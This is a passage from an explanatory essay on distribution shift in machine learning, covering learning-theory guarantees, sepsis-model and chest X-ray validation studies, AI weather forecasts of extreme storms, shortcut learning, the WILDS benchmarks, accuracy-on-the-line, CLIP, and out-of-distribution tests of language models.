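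A learner that minimises its error on the training distribution chooses the first rule, whose error is 0.7 percentage points lower. This is not due to a shortage of data, since a sample of 10,000 cases would include about 500 of type B, easily enough to show that the first rule fails on all of them. If the team counted each type B example ten times and each type A example about 0.53 times, to match the new proportions, the second rule's error would be 47 percentage points lower than the first's.

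A defender of the method can reasonably reply that the method was not given the new proportions. But a team that merely suspected the proportions might vary would have had good reason to choose the second rule. The first rule is better only where type B makes up less than about 5.7% of the cases, barely more than its share in training. The second rule's error never exceeds 6%, whatever the mix, while the first rule's can reach 100%.

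The old guarantee can be extended to this shift, as long as cases within each type stay the same. Type B became ten times as common and type A became rarer, so the error can grow at most tenfold. A rule with a true error of 0.5% on the training distribution would have an error of no more than 5% in the new place. For the earlier class of about a million rules, assuming one of them is perfect, guaranteeing that 5% limit takes about 3,700 examples instead of 370. Aaronson and colleagues define a general measure of how rare the new source's cases were in training. When some new cases never occurred in training, such as photographs with a yellow corner pixel, the measure can fall to zero and this method no longer works.

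The example also undermines the conclusion that the data collection is at fault, which would not follow even if the method were blameless. The team had collected hundreds of type B cases, but the training objective gave them little weight. In other cases, someone may have decided to use a sound classifier in an unsuitable place. Sometimes there may be nobody to blame. Leibniz warned Bernoulli that new diseases might change how long people live, and nobody could yet have collected data on those diseases.

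### Two readings of "distribution-free"

Part of the argument's appeal may come from the term "distribution-free". A reader could easily take it to mean that the guarantee holds whatever distribution the new cases come from, although the training and test cases still have to share one. Written out for a class that contains a good rule, the two claims are quite different:

- For every distribution D, a large enough sample from D will probably lead to a rule with a low error on D.
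- For every pair of distributions D and D′, a large enough sample from D will probably lead to a rule with a low error on D′.

Learning theorists have proved the first claim for classes of finite VC dimension, but the red and yellow pixels show that the second is false. Under the first claim, low error on D is no evidence about whether the method handled D′ as well as it could have. But someone who hears that a method works "for every distribution" and takes this to mean the second claim may think the method has done everything anyone could want, so that only bad data could explain a failure.

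The confusion disappears if we split the error on the new distribution into three parts:

error on D′ = training error + (true error on D − training error) + (error on D′ − true error on D).

Classical theory bounds the first bracket, the generalisation gap. In the example with types A and B, the second bracket is 45 percentage points. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the second bracket as a separate quantity that can be small only if the two distributions are related in some way. On this view, the purpose of a theory of new distributions is to make the assumed relation explicit, "not to promise distribution-free extrapolation".

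Read correctly, the first claim supports part of what the original argument says about data. The claim holds for every distribution, so it would have held for D′ if the team had drawn its sample from D′. This is a good reason to collect examples from where the classifier will be used. The reasoning assumes that the hypothesis class contains a good rule for D′ and that the team can sample from D′ before it needs the classifier. A team can take pictures with a night-vision camera before deploying a classifier for it, but can't collect next year's news articles because they haven't been written yet.

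### What remains of the excuse

A narrower argument survives these objections:

1. A method has nothing to go on except its data and the assumptions that its designers build into it.
2. Sometimes two possible new distributions fit all of this equally well but require opposite answers, so no method can do well on both.
3. A method is at fault for a failure only if people had reason to expect better from an accessible alternative with the same data and assumptions.
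4. So if there was no such alternative, the method is not at fault, and only new data or a further assumption could have helped.

Wolpert could correctly object that any reason to expect an alternative to do better must depend on an assumption about which problems are likely. But expecting a classifier to do well on new photographs from its own site depends on such an assumption too.

This argument excuses every method that fails after people swap the words "cat" and "dog", and every learner that guesses wrongly about the even-numbered points, but not the classifier that fails on type B, at least if its developers had reason to think the proportions might change. It also would not excuse a classifier that confused cats with dogs whenever the corner pixel turned yellow, because nobody expects the alternatives to do that.

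The classifier that detects a cat club's logo is harder to judge. Its training photographs fit "has the logo" and "is a cat" equally well, which is a reason to excuse its failure. But whether the failure is excusable depends on whether other methods would have learned to recognise cats from the same photographs, which only experiments can show.

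## The argument that deployed systems must handle new distributions

The excuse is about who or what is at fault, but people who rely on a system also need to know whether its answers will be right. A hospital whose prediction model misses patients gains little from learning that every other method would have missed them too. The other side of the dispute starts from this practical concern. Its argument has three premises and a conclusion:

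1. The cases that a system meets in use differ from its training cases.
2. Developers cannot foresee the difference well enough to collect examples beforehand.
3. Errors on the new cases can be costly.
4. So we must judge a learning method on new distributions, and not only by its true error on the old one.

Field studies give good support to premises 1 and 3. Premise 2 is true less often.

### Why the cases change

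A model that warns doctors about a disease could meet unfamiliar cases for at least six reasons:

- Time: treatments, equipment and patients change after training.
- Place: another hospital treats older patients or uses different scanners.
- Selection: the training records cover only patients whom a doctor chose to test, but the model scores everyone.
- Adversaries: someone alters the inputs to get a particular answer, as senders of spam reword messages to get past a filter.
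- Rarity: a case is so unusual that the training sample contains nothing like it.
- The system's own effect: doctors who see a warning give antibiotics sooner, which changes the records that the model scores next.

Cases can be rare without any change of distribution. If a certain kind of storm comes once in 200 years on average, a 40-year record has about an 82% chance of containing none, even in a stable climate. Errors on such storms, like those on the midget lions, count towards ε. At the opposite extreme, adversaries can choose their cases after finding out what the system gets wrong, so there may be no stable distribution at all.

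Some critics conclude that the same-distribution assumption is pointless for real systems. They say that in organisms, stock markets and traffic, everything is correlated with everything else, and a small intervention can produce a state that nobody has recorded. For example, a slight adjustment meant to help the immune system fight an infection might set off a runaway reaction called a cytokine storm. These critics consider the problems that fit the assumption already solved, short of data or uninteresting. Defenders answer that textbooks state the assumption openly, so the theorems are true even where it is unrealistic, and that many unsolved problems do fit it. In video classification, for instance, successive frames resemble each other, but each training example is a whole video, and a developer can sample videos independently.

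The defenders are right about correlation, because PAC guarantees allow the variables within a case to depend on each other in any way. The critics have a better point about interventions, which create cases that the old distribution did not produce. For video, independent draws are also not enough to extend the guarantee to future videos, since next year's distribution may differ from this year's.

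### A sepsis model in new hospitals

Every 15 minutes, the Epic Sepsis Model scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection in which organs stop working properly. Epic, which sells health-record software, developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The first version was a regression formula, not a neural network.

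In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They measured the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but the Michigan figure was 0.63. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays and still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis (67%).

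This drop reflects a change in what the model had to predict as well as the move to a new hospital. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a stricter clinical definition and left out alerts that came after a clinician had already acted. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the one that matters to patients.

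Results elsewhere varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports scores from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside evaluations of the model's first version, so the model did worse than guessing in at least one of them. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three evaluations into an average of 0.65 and found that chance explained almost none of the variation between sites.

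In 2022, Epic released a second version that each hospital can tune on its own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions on 227,091 encounters in four US health systems. The new version was better at every site, with AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Local tuning may explain some of the improvement, but Epic had also switched to a different type of model, and the researchers had no untuned copy of the new version to test.

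The sites still needed different thresholds. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to flag every patient who scored 14 or more, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia had to flag only those who scored 37 or more. Emory's threshold would have caught fewer than 60% of the cases in Michigan. Even with a threshold suited to each site, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

An alert could also lead to a patient being counted as having sepsis, because it may prompt a doctor to order antibiotics and a culture, and the researchers' definition of sepsis relied partly on those orders. This would make the alert look correct. The researchers found that sepsis rates had stayed close to their earlier levels, which suggests that the effect was small.

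### X-rays that reveal their hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three US sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network in Indiana. Of the Mount Sinai X-rays, 34.2% were labelled as showing pneumonia, compared with only about 1% of the others. A neural network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai data had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two sources combined, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

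Much of the higher figure came from telling the two hospitals apart. The same network scored 0.805 on the Mount Sinai X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH ones. A rule that ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient scored 0.861 on the combined set. A separate network, trained to identify the source of an X-ray, was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from each hospital. It could use the metal tokens that technicians place on patients to mark left and right, but most other parts of the image also indicated the hospital.

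To test whether this caused the poor results elsewhere, the researchers built five training sets of 20,000 patients. Half of the patients in each came from NIH and half from Mount Sinai, and the overall pneumonia rate was always 5%. Only its division between the hospitals changed:

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
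| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital an X-ray came from did not predict the disease, the network did equally well at the hospitals it was trained on and in Indiana. The more strongly the hospital predicted the disease, the better the network did at the training hospitals and the worse it tended to do in Indiana. Zech and colleagues distinguish this from overfitting in the traditional sense, because all the results were measured on X-rays held out of training. The network is a real counterpart to the hypothetical classifier that looks for a cat club's logo.

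A smaller drop does not necessarily mean a higher score at the new hospital. Networks trained on a single hospital showed no significant drop in Indiana, but they scored only 0.725 and 0.756 there, compared with 0.815 for the network with the large drop. These differences are uncertain because Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia. Still, a hospital in Indiana should judge a network by its score there rather than by the size of the drop.

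### Storms stronger than any in training

Developers of AI weather models usually train them on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, took the data for 1979–2015 and removed every sample in which air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. Stronger storms have lower pressure, so this removed roughly all tropical cyclones in Categories 3 to 5 on the five-category strength scale. They trained a neural network, FourCastNet, on the remaining data. As a control, they also trained it on a set of the same size, made by removing samples at random while keeping the strong storms. They then tested both kinds of network on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018–2023, in which the pressure fell below 970 hectopascals.

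The control networks forecast the storms' growth fairly well. The networks trained without strong storms barely forecast pressures below 980 hPa. When started from a storm that had already passed the 988 hPa limit, they predicted that it would weaken. Nothing in these forecasts indicated that they were unreliable. Both kinds of network were about equally accurate on ordinary global weather, so an average score would not have revealed the problem.

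FourCastNet did much better when its training data included similar storms from another region. Sun and colleagues trained further versions after removing strong cyclones from only one region, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic. These versions forecast pressures well below 970 hPa for many of the Category 5 storms in that region. Strong storms from outside the tropics, which were in every version's training data, did not help, probably because different physical processes drive them.

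Record-breaking weather provides a natural test that doesn't require removing storms by hand. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, collected local temperatures and wind speeds that broke the records of 1979–2017. Global warming makes heat records frequent, and there were 162,751 in 2020 alone, counting each place and time separately. Three AI models mostly beat the leading physics-based model across all weather, but they did worse than it on the records at almost every forecast range. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the record, as if the forecasts had a soft cap near the old extreme. Choosing events by their outcome can favour a model that predicts too many extremes, so the researchers also chose events by what the models had forecast, and the physics-based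 model still did better.

Newer AI models have forecast real cyclones very well. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) tested Google DeepMind's WeatherNext Cyclones on storms from 2023–2025. Its forecasts of path, strength and size were about as accurate as forecasts that leading operational models made a day or more later. Five days ahead, its average position error was 230 km, compared with 370 km for the leading global physics-based system. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that a related model, FGN, forecast location better than the same physics-based system for about 90% of 41 storms from 2025, although it still underestimated peak winds.

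These successes do not refute Sun and colleagues, because nobody withheld strong storms from the training data. WeatherNext Cyclones learned from a database of nearly 5,000 cyclones, and its developers retrained it for each test year with data up to the end of the previous year. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) poses a closer challenge. Its model, StormGen, was trained without the most extreme rainstorms but generated many that exceeded the extremes in its training data. Neural networks can therefore extrapolate in this way, but generating a plausible extreme storm is a different task from forecasting that a particular storm will become extreme.

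### What the argument can demand

Premise 2 fits the cyclone example better than the hospital examples. Nobody can yet collect data on the record storms of the next decade. But the Indiana X-rays already existed, and a hospital can test a sepsis model on its own records before turning on the alerts.

Where premise 2 is true, it is a problem for the conclusion, because developers cannot test a method on cases they cannot foresee. They can only test it on similar changes, by holding out whole hospitals, the most recent years or the strongest storms. These tests are informative if the next change resembles the ones tested. The argument therefore supports judging methods by such tests.

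The amount of testing a system needs also depends on the harm its errors can do. A high error rate on unfamiliar users may be acceptable in a film recommender, but missing a case of sepsis or failing to forecast a Category 5 storm can kill people, which justifies testing sepsis and storm models much more before anyone relies on them.

### Whether the assumption always fails

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, defend a much stronger version of premise 1. They argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches human intelligence across the board, is impossible. Their reasoning about learning runs as follows:

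1. Human intelligence and its surroundings are complex systems, and such systems are non-ergodic.
2. For a non-ergodic process, the distribution in use always differs from the training distribution.
3. Low error in training and testing therefore guarantees nothing about the future.
4. So machines cannot acquire adequate models of intelligent behaviour.

A process is ergodic if the average along one long history equals the average over all possible histories. Landgrebe and Smith give a gambling example from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average wealth over all players grows by 5% a round. But one win and one loss together multiply a player's wealth by 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5% a round.

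This example counts against step 2. Wealth in the game is non-ergodic, but the multipliers are independent draws from one fixed distribution. A learner could estimate the odds of each multiplier from past rounds, and the estimate would hold for future ones. Landgrebe and Smith warn that such a simple example does not carry over to real complex systems. If so, step 2 needs a separate argument, because non-ergodicity alone does not imply that the distribution a learner faces will change.

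Step 4 does not follow from step 3 either, because a method without a guarantee can still succeed. Landgrebe and Smith hold that the human brain responds adequately to non-ergodic processes without preparation. If so, success is possible without a same-distribution guarantee, and they need another reason to think machines cannot succeed.

Practical results also count against Landgrebe and Smith's argument. They extend their claim to "all of inanimate nature", yet AI models trained on past weather data predict later weather better, on average, than the leading physics-based models. They concede that language models are very effective in software engineering when people carefully review the output, even though every new program differs from earlier ones. They are right that leaked test answers have inflated benchmark scores, and they acknowledge that this does not prove their thesis. But they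 also predict that constantly renewed tests will show that machines cannot handle sequences of words absent from their training data. This prediction is hard to defend because, as they admit, models already do measurably well on tests designed to resist leaks. Only step 3 of their argument holds up, and it is a reason for caution but not a proof of impossibility.

### Retraining as cases arrive

If the distribution keeps changing, developers can keep collecting new cases and retraining. Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI systems act as people intend, describes in *Low stakes alignment* when this would be enough. A situation is "low-stakes" if any small group of decisions has little effect, so only average behaviour over periods much longer than retraining takes matters. In such a situation, the system may do badly for a while when the inputs change, but it adapts before the losses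 become large.

Formally, suppose the system makes T decisions, each of which can do at most ρ units of harm, and new data can influence the system only after a delay of k decisions. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that always acts as intended, to at most a constant times ρk√T. If the constant and ρ are both 1 and k is 10, the limit is 1,000 units after 10,000 decisions, or 0.1 per decision, and 10,000 units after a million decisions, or 0.01 per decision.

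A standard training method meets a limit of this kind when the loss function is convex (bowl-shaped) and the rule the method has to match stays fixed. Neural networks do not have convex losses, but Christiano expects them to behave similarly, based on a heuristic argument rather than a proof. The reasoning also depends on developers being able to score each decision correctly. If a hospital retrained its sepsis model on faulty billing codes, the model would reproduce the errors in those codes.

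Retraining is not enough when one error does irreversible harm, or when many errors happen before the new data take effect. Data from a record cyclone can improve later forecasts, but they come too late to help the first city it hits. Christiano treats the low-stakes setting as an easier part of a larger problem, with catastrophes left to the other part. A low-stakes setting can still be unsafe, because many small changes can add up to a disaster if people cannot understand what the system is doing.

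### Widening the training distribution

Developers can also include the expected changes in the training data, for example by combining data from many hospitals. For rare events, simulation can supply cases missing from the historical record. One example starts from Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) used a weather model to find small changes to Fiona's starting conditions that would send it west into the US East Coast, on a path like Hurricane Sandy's in 2012. The simulated storm's lowest pressure was more than 20 hectopascals below Sandy's. Hakim and Agrawal suggest using such storms as synthetic training data, among other purposes.

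More varied training data can create new shortcuts. When Zech and colleagues combined data from two hospitals with very different pneumonia rates, the network could use the hospital as a clue. Errors in a simulator's physics can also become errors in a model trained on simulated cases. And developers cannot include situations in the training data that no one has imagined or that were impossible when they trained the system.

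### Holding back when unsure

A system could instead recognise an unfamiliar case and ask a person for help, or do something safe until help arrives. Suppose a coffee-making robot has trained only on uncluttered worktops and finds a vase in its way. Its training data do not show whether breaking the vase would be good, bad or unimportant. A person could tell it, and if the robot asked only when it needed to, nobody would have to supervise it constantly.

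Some evidence suggests that letting agents quit can make them safer with little loss of helpfulness. Vamshi Krishna Bonagiri, Benjamin Plaut and colleagues told language-model agents that they could quit a task, and should do so unless they could rule out harmful consequences. On scales from 0 to 3, safety rose by 0.4 and helpfulness fell by 0.03. Researchers have also proved that some learners can avoid catastrophe while asking for help less and less often.

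The difficulty is detecting that a case is unfamiliar. FourCastNet gave no sign that its forecasts of unseen storms were unreliable. Tu Trinh, Plaut and colleagues found that sophisticated detectors failed to recognise when video-game agents were pursuing the wrong goal in a changed game. They got better results from a simple rule that made the agent ask for help after a long time on a level without solving it.

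A system that asks for help also needs someone who can answer in time. At the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, staff would have had to handle 21 to 35 sepsis alerts for each case that developed within the next 12 hours, and requests for help would add to that load. Epic already advises hospitals to disregard the second model's scores in the first hour if there is no blood count yet. In Michigan, 30% of encounters with sepsis met the sepsis criteria within that hour and without a blood count, so in those cases the model produced no usable score before the sepsis began.

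## How well trained networks carry over to new distributions

When a sepsis model does worse in a new hospital, the patients, the record-keeping and the definition of sepsis may all have changed. Experiments can separate these causes because researchers control the training data and how the test data differ from it. Researchers can also compare other methods on the same data, which helps them judge whether the original method is at fault.

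### Shortcuts

A classifier that looks for a cat club's logo is using a shortcut, defined in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) as a rule that does well on new cases from the training distribution but fails on other cases that people expect it to handle. They use "overfitting" only for rules that fail even on new cases from the training distribution.

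One example is a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with this arrangement, but it did no better than guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned to use their location instead of their appearance. A rule that counted white pixels would also have fitted the training pictures, since the moons were smaller, so the pictures alone don't show which of these rules people want.

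The choice of network still mattered. Each unit in this network had its own weight for every pixel, so the network could easily learn positions. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the image, could not have taken this shortcut with the same data. It might still have counted white pixels.

The shortcuts networks learn from photographs are often real regularities. Cows usually stand on grass, so networks learn to use grass as a clue and then misclassify a cow on a beach. A network given a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin texture classified it as an elephant, because texture is a good guide to most objects in standard datasets. Geirhos and colleagues warn that larger datasets do not remove such clues. Animals also use shortcuts. Researchers found that rats in one maze experiment, which seemed to distinguish subtle colours,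 were smelling the paint.

### Measured drops on real data

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, assembled ten datasets in which the source changes as it might in practice. They trained standard networks and compared their scores with and without the change. Four of the results were:

| Task | What changes | Accuracy without the change | Accuracy with the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find tumours in tissue slides | Hospital | 93.2% | 70.3% |
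| Identify a genetic change from images of cells | Experimental batch | 39.8% | 29.9% |
| Find heads of wheat in photographs | Place and time | 63.3% | 49.6% |
| Complete names in computer code | Software project | 75.4% | 67.9% |

Some of these drops could arise because the new cases are harder for any network. For example, wheat grows more densely in some regions, and densely packed heads are harder to find. Koh and colleagues therefore tested two networks on the same kind of new fields, one trained only on the old source and the other on a mixture of old and new. The second scored 13.7 percentage points higher, so the change of source did hurt performance, although even the second network reached only 63.3%. The comparison for tumours is weaker because the two scores come from different hospitals' slides. The score at the new hospital also varied between repeated training runs, with a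 standard deviation of 6.4 points.

Koh and colleagues selected datasets for WILDS in which a change of source caused a large drop in performance, so WILDS cannot be used to estimate how often such drops occur. They rejected datasets in which a change of source hardly affected performance, including some on recognising objects in images taken from cars in different places and some on judging the sentiment of reviews by different users.

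The usual training method, plain training, minimises the average loss over all the training data. They also tested three methods designed for such changes. CORAL adds a penalty when the network's internal features have different averages or correlations in different training sources. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features for which the same final classifier works best in every source. Group DRO concentrates on whichever source or group currently has the highest loss.

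None of the three methods was better overall than plain training. On tumours at the new hospital, they scored between 59.5% and 68.4%, compared with 70.3% for plain training. The clear exception was detecting toxic comments, where Group DRO raised accuracy for the worst-scoring demographic group from 56% to 70%. The training data already included these groups, so Group DRO only had to give them more weight, as in the earlier example with cases of types A and B.

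Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, had similarly found that plain training, when implemented carefully, matched or beat eight specialised methods on images. They used seven collections, each containing several sources, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. For each test they withheld one source and trained on the others. They searched the settings of every method equally and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks.

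It also beat the best previously published results on four standard collections, by 0.8 to 2 percentage points on average. Part of that advantage probably came from larger networks and from randomly cropping, flipping and recolouring the training images. Some earlier papers also did not say how they had chosen their settings, so they may have tuned them on the test data, which a team with no data from the new source could not do. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) likewise attributes most of the earlier reported gains to inconsistent evaluation.

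These findings partly defend plain training, since it is unfair to criticise it for lacking specialised methods if those methods do no better with the same data. But researchers can also use a larger network and altered training images, and the results suggest that these help.

### Accuracy on the line

When accuracy falls on a new source, the drop may be predictable. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and tested them on several pairs of sources. For each pair, they plotted each model's accuracy on the new source against its accuracy on held-out cases from the training source. On many of these graphs, the points lay almost exactly on a straight line.

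R², a common measure of fit, is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight line accounts for. It was 0.997 for 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on a rebuilt version of its test set, and 0.984 for 162 models that classified satellite images from later years. The fit was weaker for animals photographed by new camera traps, where R² was 0.536 for networks trained from scratch.

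Old methods, such as comparing each image with its nearest neighbours in the training set, fell on the same lines as modern networks. So did networks at different stages of training, and networks trained on between 1% and 80% of the CIFAR-10 training images. More data from the same source therefore improved a model's accuracy on both sources, but did not make it more accurate on the new source than other models with the same accuracy on the original source.

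A perfect line still permits a large fall in accuracy, because the two scores need not be equal. Miller and colleagues explain how with a simple mathematical model. Two classes form round clouds of points in many dimensions, with centres at μ and −μ and a spread of σ. A linear classifier with weights θ has an accuracy of Φ(m), where Φ converts a distance into a probability using the bell curve, and

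m = θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖).

This is the distance from a cloud's centre to the classifier's boundary, measured in units of the spread. In the new source, the centres are at μ′ and −μ′, where μ′ = αμ + βΔ and Δ is a random direction. The spread becomes γσ. Substituting these into the formula gives

m′ = (α/γ)m + β(θ·Δ) / (γσ‖θ‖).

In a high-dimensional space, a random direction is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to weights chosen beforehand, so the second term is close to zero and m′ ≈ (α/γ)m. Miller and colleagues stretch the axes of their graphs to show m and m′ instead of the accuracies. Every classifier then lies close to the same line, with slope α/γ.

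Suppose that the clouds move closer together, so that their centres are half as far apart but their spread stays the same. The slope is then 0.5, which gives these accuracies:

| Training source | New source |
|---|---|
| 80% | 66% |
| 90% | 74% |
| 95% | 79% |
| 99% | 88% |

The classifiers rank the same on both sources, but the best one makes 12 times as many errors on the new source. A hospital could therefore use another hospital's test scores to choose between models if it knew that the linear relationship held, but it would need its own data to measure the chosen model's accuracy.

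This result predicts that models will line up below the diagonal, whereas the classical bounds for related sources only limit the difference between the two accuracies to some measure of the distance between the distributions. But the simple model applies only if the shift is unrelated to the features a classifier has learned to use. Miller and colleagues point out that an adversary who knows θ can choose Δ to make the second term large. A change that removes a shortcut could also make that term large, even without an adversary.

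### Shifts that break the line

Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. On the tumour slides from WILDS, networks with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals scored from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new hospital. Averaging ten training runs for each kind of network did not remove the variation. When they added random noise to CIFAR-10 images, R² was 0.44, compared with 0.93 when the noise had the same pattern of correlations as the images.

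Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the close linear relationship between accuracy on the old and new sources is a warning about the benchmarks. If a model relies on a shortcut that fails in the new source, relying on it more should raise accuracy on the old source and lower it on the new one. A benchmark where both accuracies rise together probably doesn't contain a harmful change of this kind. They argue that this also explains why plain training so often beats specialised methods, which are meant to protect against the kind of change that the benchmarks leave out.

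Zech and colleagues' X-rays had the missing kind of change. Using the hospital as a clue helped at the training hospitals and tended to hurt in Indiana. The experiment shows that the pattern the critics expect can occur, although it varied the training data, whereas an accuracy-on-the-line graph usually compares models trained on the same source.

Noise in the training labels can also reverse the relationship. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) prove for a linear classifier that wrong labels, combined with many features irrelevant to the task, can lead to a large error on a new source. The earlier example of the planks shows how. The learner with 10,000 irrelevant facts spreads a measurement error of 1 cm over about 5,000 of them. In the original timber yard, the irrelevant facts vary in such a way that these tiny adjustments mostly cancel, and the typical error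 is 0.014 cm. If the facts about the planks in another yard all push the prediction in the same direction, the adjustments add up to 1 cm, about 70 times as much.

An average can hide a reversal as well. Suppose that model A is more accurate than model B at the hospital where both were trained, and that they have these accuracies at a second hospital:

| Patients at the second hospital | Model A | Model B |
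|---|---|---|
| First group (75%) | 78% | 80% |
| Second group (25%) | 98% | 80% |
| All | 83% | 80% |

A has the better overall score at both hospitals, although B is better for three quarters of the patients at the second. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that searches existing benchmarks for such groups. The researchers' university reports in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (MIT EECS) that some of the best chest X-ray models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another.

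A search through many possible groups can turn up reversals by chance, so this evidence is strongest when the patients in a group have something recognisable in common. The researchers report that this is true of the groups they found. Accuracy on the line therefore describes many tested shifts well, but a hospital could not safely rely on it for a particular set of patients.

### Broad training or familiar cases?

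Training on far more varied data is one way to avoid narrow shortcuts. CLIP, a network that OpenAI released in 2021, learned to match images with captions from the web. It recognised sketches, cartoons and other unusual versions of ImageNet's objects much more accurately than networks trained on ImageNet did. But the web contains plenty of sketches and cartoons, so CLIP's training data may have included similar images, and the tests may have been out-of-distribution only for the older networks.

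*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) tested this explanation by removing training images that resembled the test images more closely than ImageNet's training images did. CLIP models trained on the remaining images lost little accuracy and still did far better than comparable ImageNet models, so close matches to individual test images were not the main reason for CLIP's success.

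*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) made a more drastic cut to the training data by removing whole styles. It trained CLIP only on natural photographs, without drawings or other artistic renditions, and compared it with CLIP models trained on equally large mixed samples. The two kinds of model did about equally well on new natural photographs. On most sets of renditions, the photograph-only model's corrected accuracy was about 0.4 times that of the mixed model. Renditions made up only about 8% to 14% of the mixed data.

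The two results are compatible. CLIP does not need training images that closely resemble the test drawings, but it does much worse if its training data contain hardly any drawings. Similarly, after training on strong storms in one region, FourCastNet could forecast storms in another that were stronger than any in its training data for that second region. Broad data seem to help partly because they cover more kinds of case, so a test case is more likely to be a new example of a familiar kind. The distinction between a new example and a new kind may not matter to a user if the data cover what the system will encounter, but it matters when someone cites good results on drawings as evidence that a model will cope with a kind of image missing from the web.

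Models may also learn to rely less on misleading clues in general. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two vision-language models on examples where the usual clues mislead, then tested them on kinds of misleading clue absent from that training. Accuracy on these tests rose as the training examples became more varied, so some of what the models learned carried over. But accuracy on ordinary images fell, perhaps because the models had been using the same sort of clue to get those right.

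### What counts as new for a language model

The researchers who removed drawings from CLIP's training data could tell which test images were of a new kind. This is much harder for a language model trained on a large part of the public written record, especially if its developer keeps the exact contents of the training data secret. A test question can use a sentence that nobody has written before and still pose a familiar kind of problem, such as adding the prices of three items. Such sentences are easy to find, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^80 strings of 20 words, and hardly any of them have ever appeared.

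A question may be worded in a new way but belong to a familiar type of problem, or it may belong to a new type but need only familiar steps to solve. Further training after pretraining, including reinforcement learning, makes it even less clear what counts as new. Calling a question "out of distribution" is informative only if one specifies whether the wording, the type of problem or the steps were missing from the model's training.

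In *Position*, Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on strings such as "aabb" and "aaabbb", which follow two rules. The numbers of a's and b's are equal, and no a comes after a b. The researchers then gave the model openings such as "abaa", which break the second rule and so could never occur in training. The model still completed the string with equal numbers of a's and b's 43.7% of the time, averaged over 20 training runs, while an untrained model never did.

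The test loss could not have predicted this, because it measures only how well the model predicts strings from the training distribution, and none of those strings have an impossible opening. Reizinger and colleagues trained two more versions, adding examples that encouraged or discouraged equal numbers after such openings. All three models reached the same minimal test loss but differed greatly in how often they followed the rule. As with the yellow corner pixel, the training data did not determine the answer, so the 43.7% must have come from the model's inductive bias.

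A similar problem can remain even though a real language model may have seen something like most of the prompts it receives. Reizinger and colleagues prove that two models can have almost identical test losses and still differ in whether they can learn a task from examples in the prompt, if prompts of that kind are rare enough. An excellent average score on ordinary text therefore does not establish whether a model will succeed on unusual requests.

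### Altered reasoning problems

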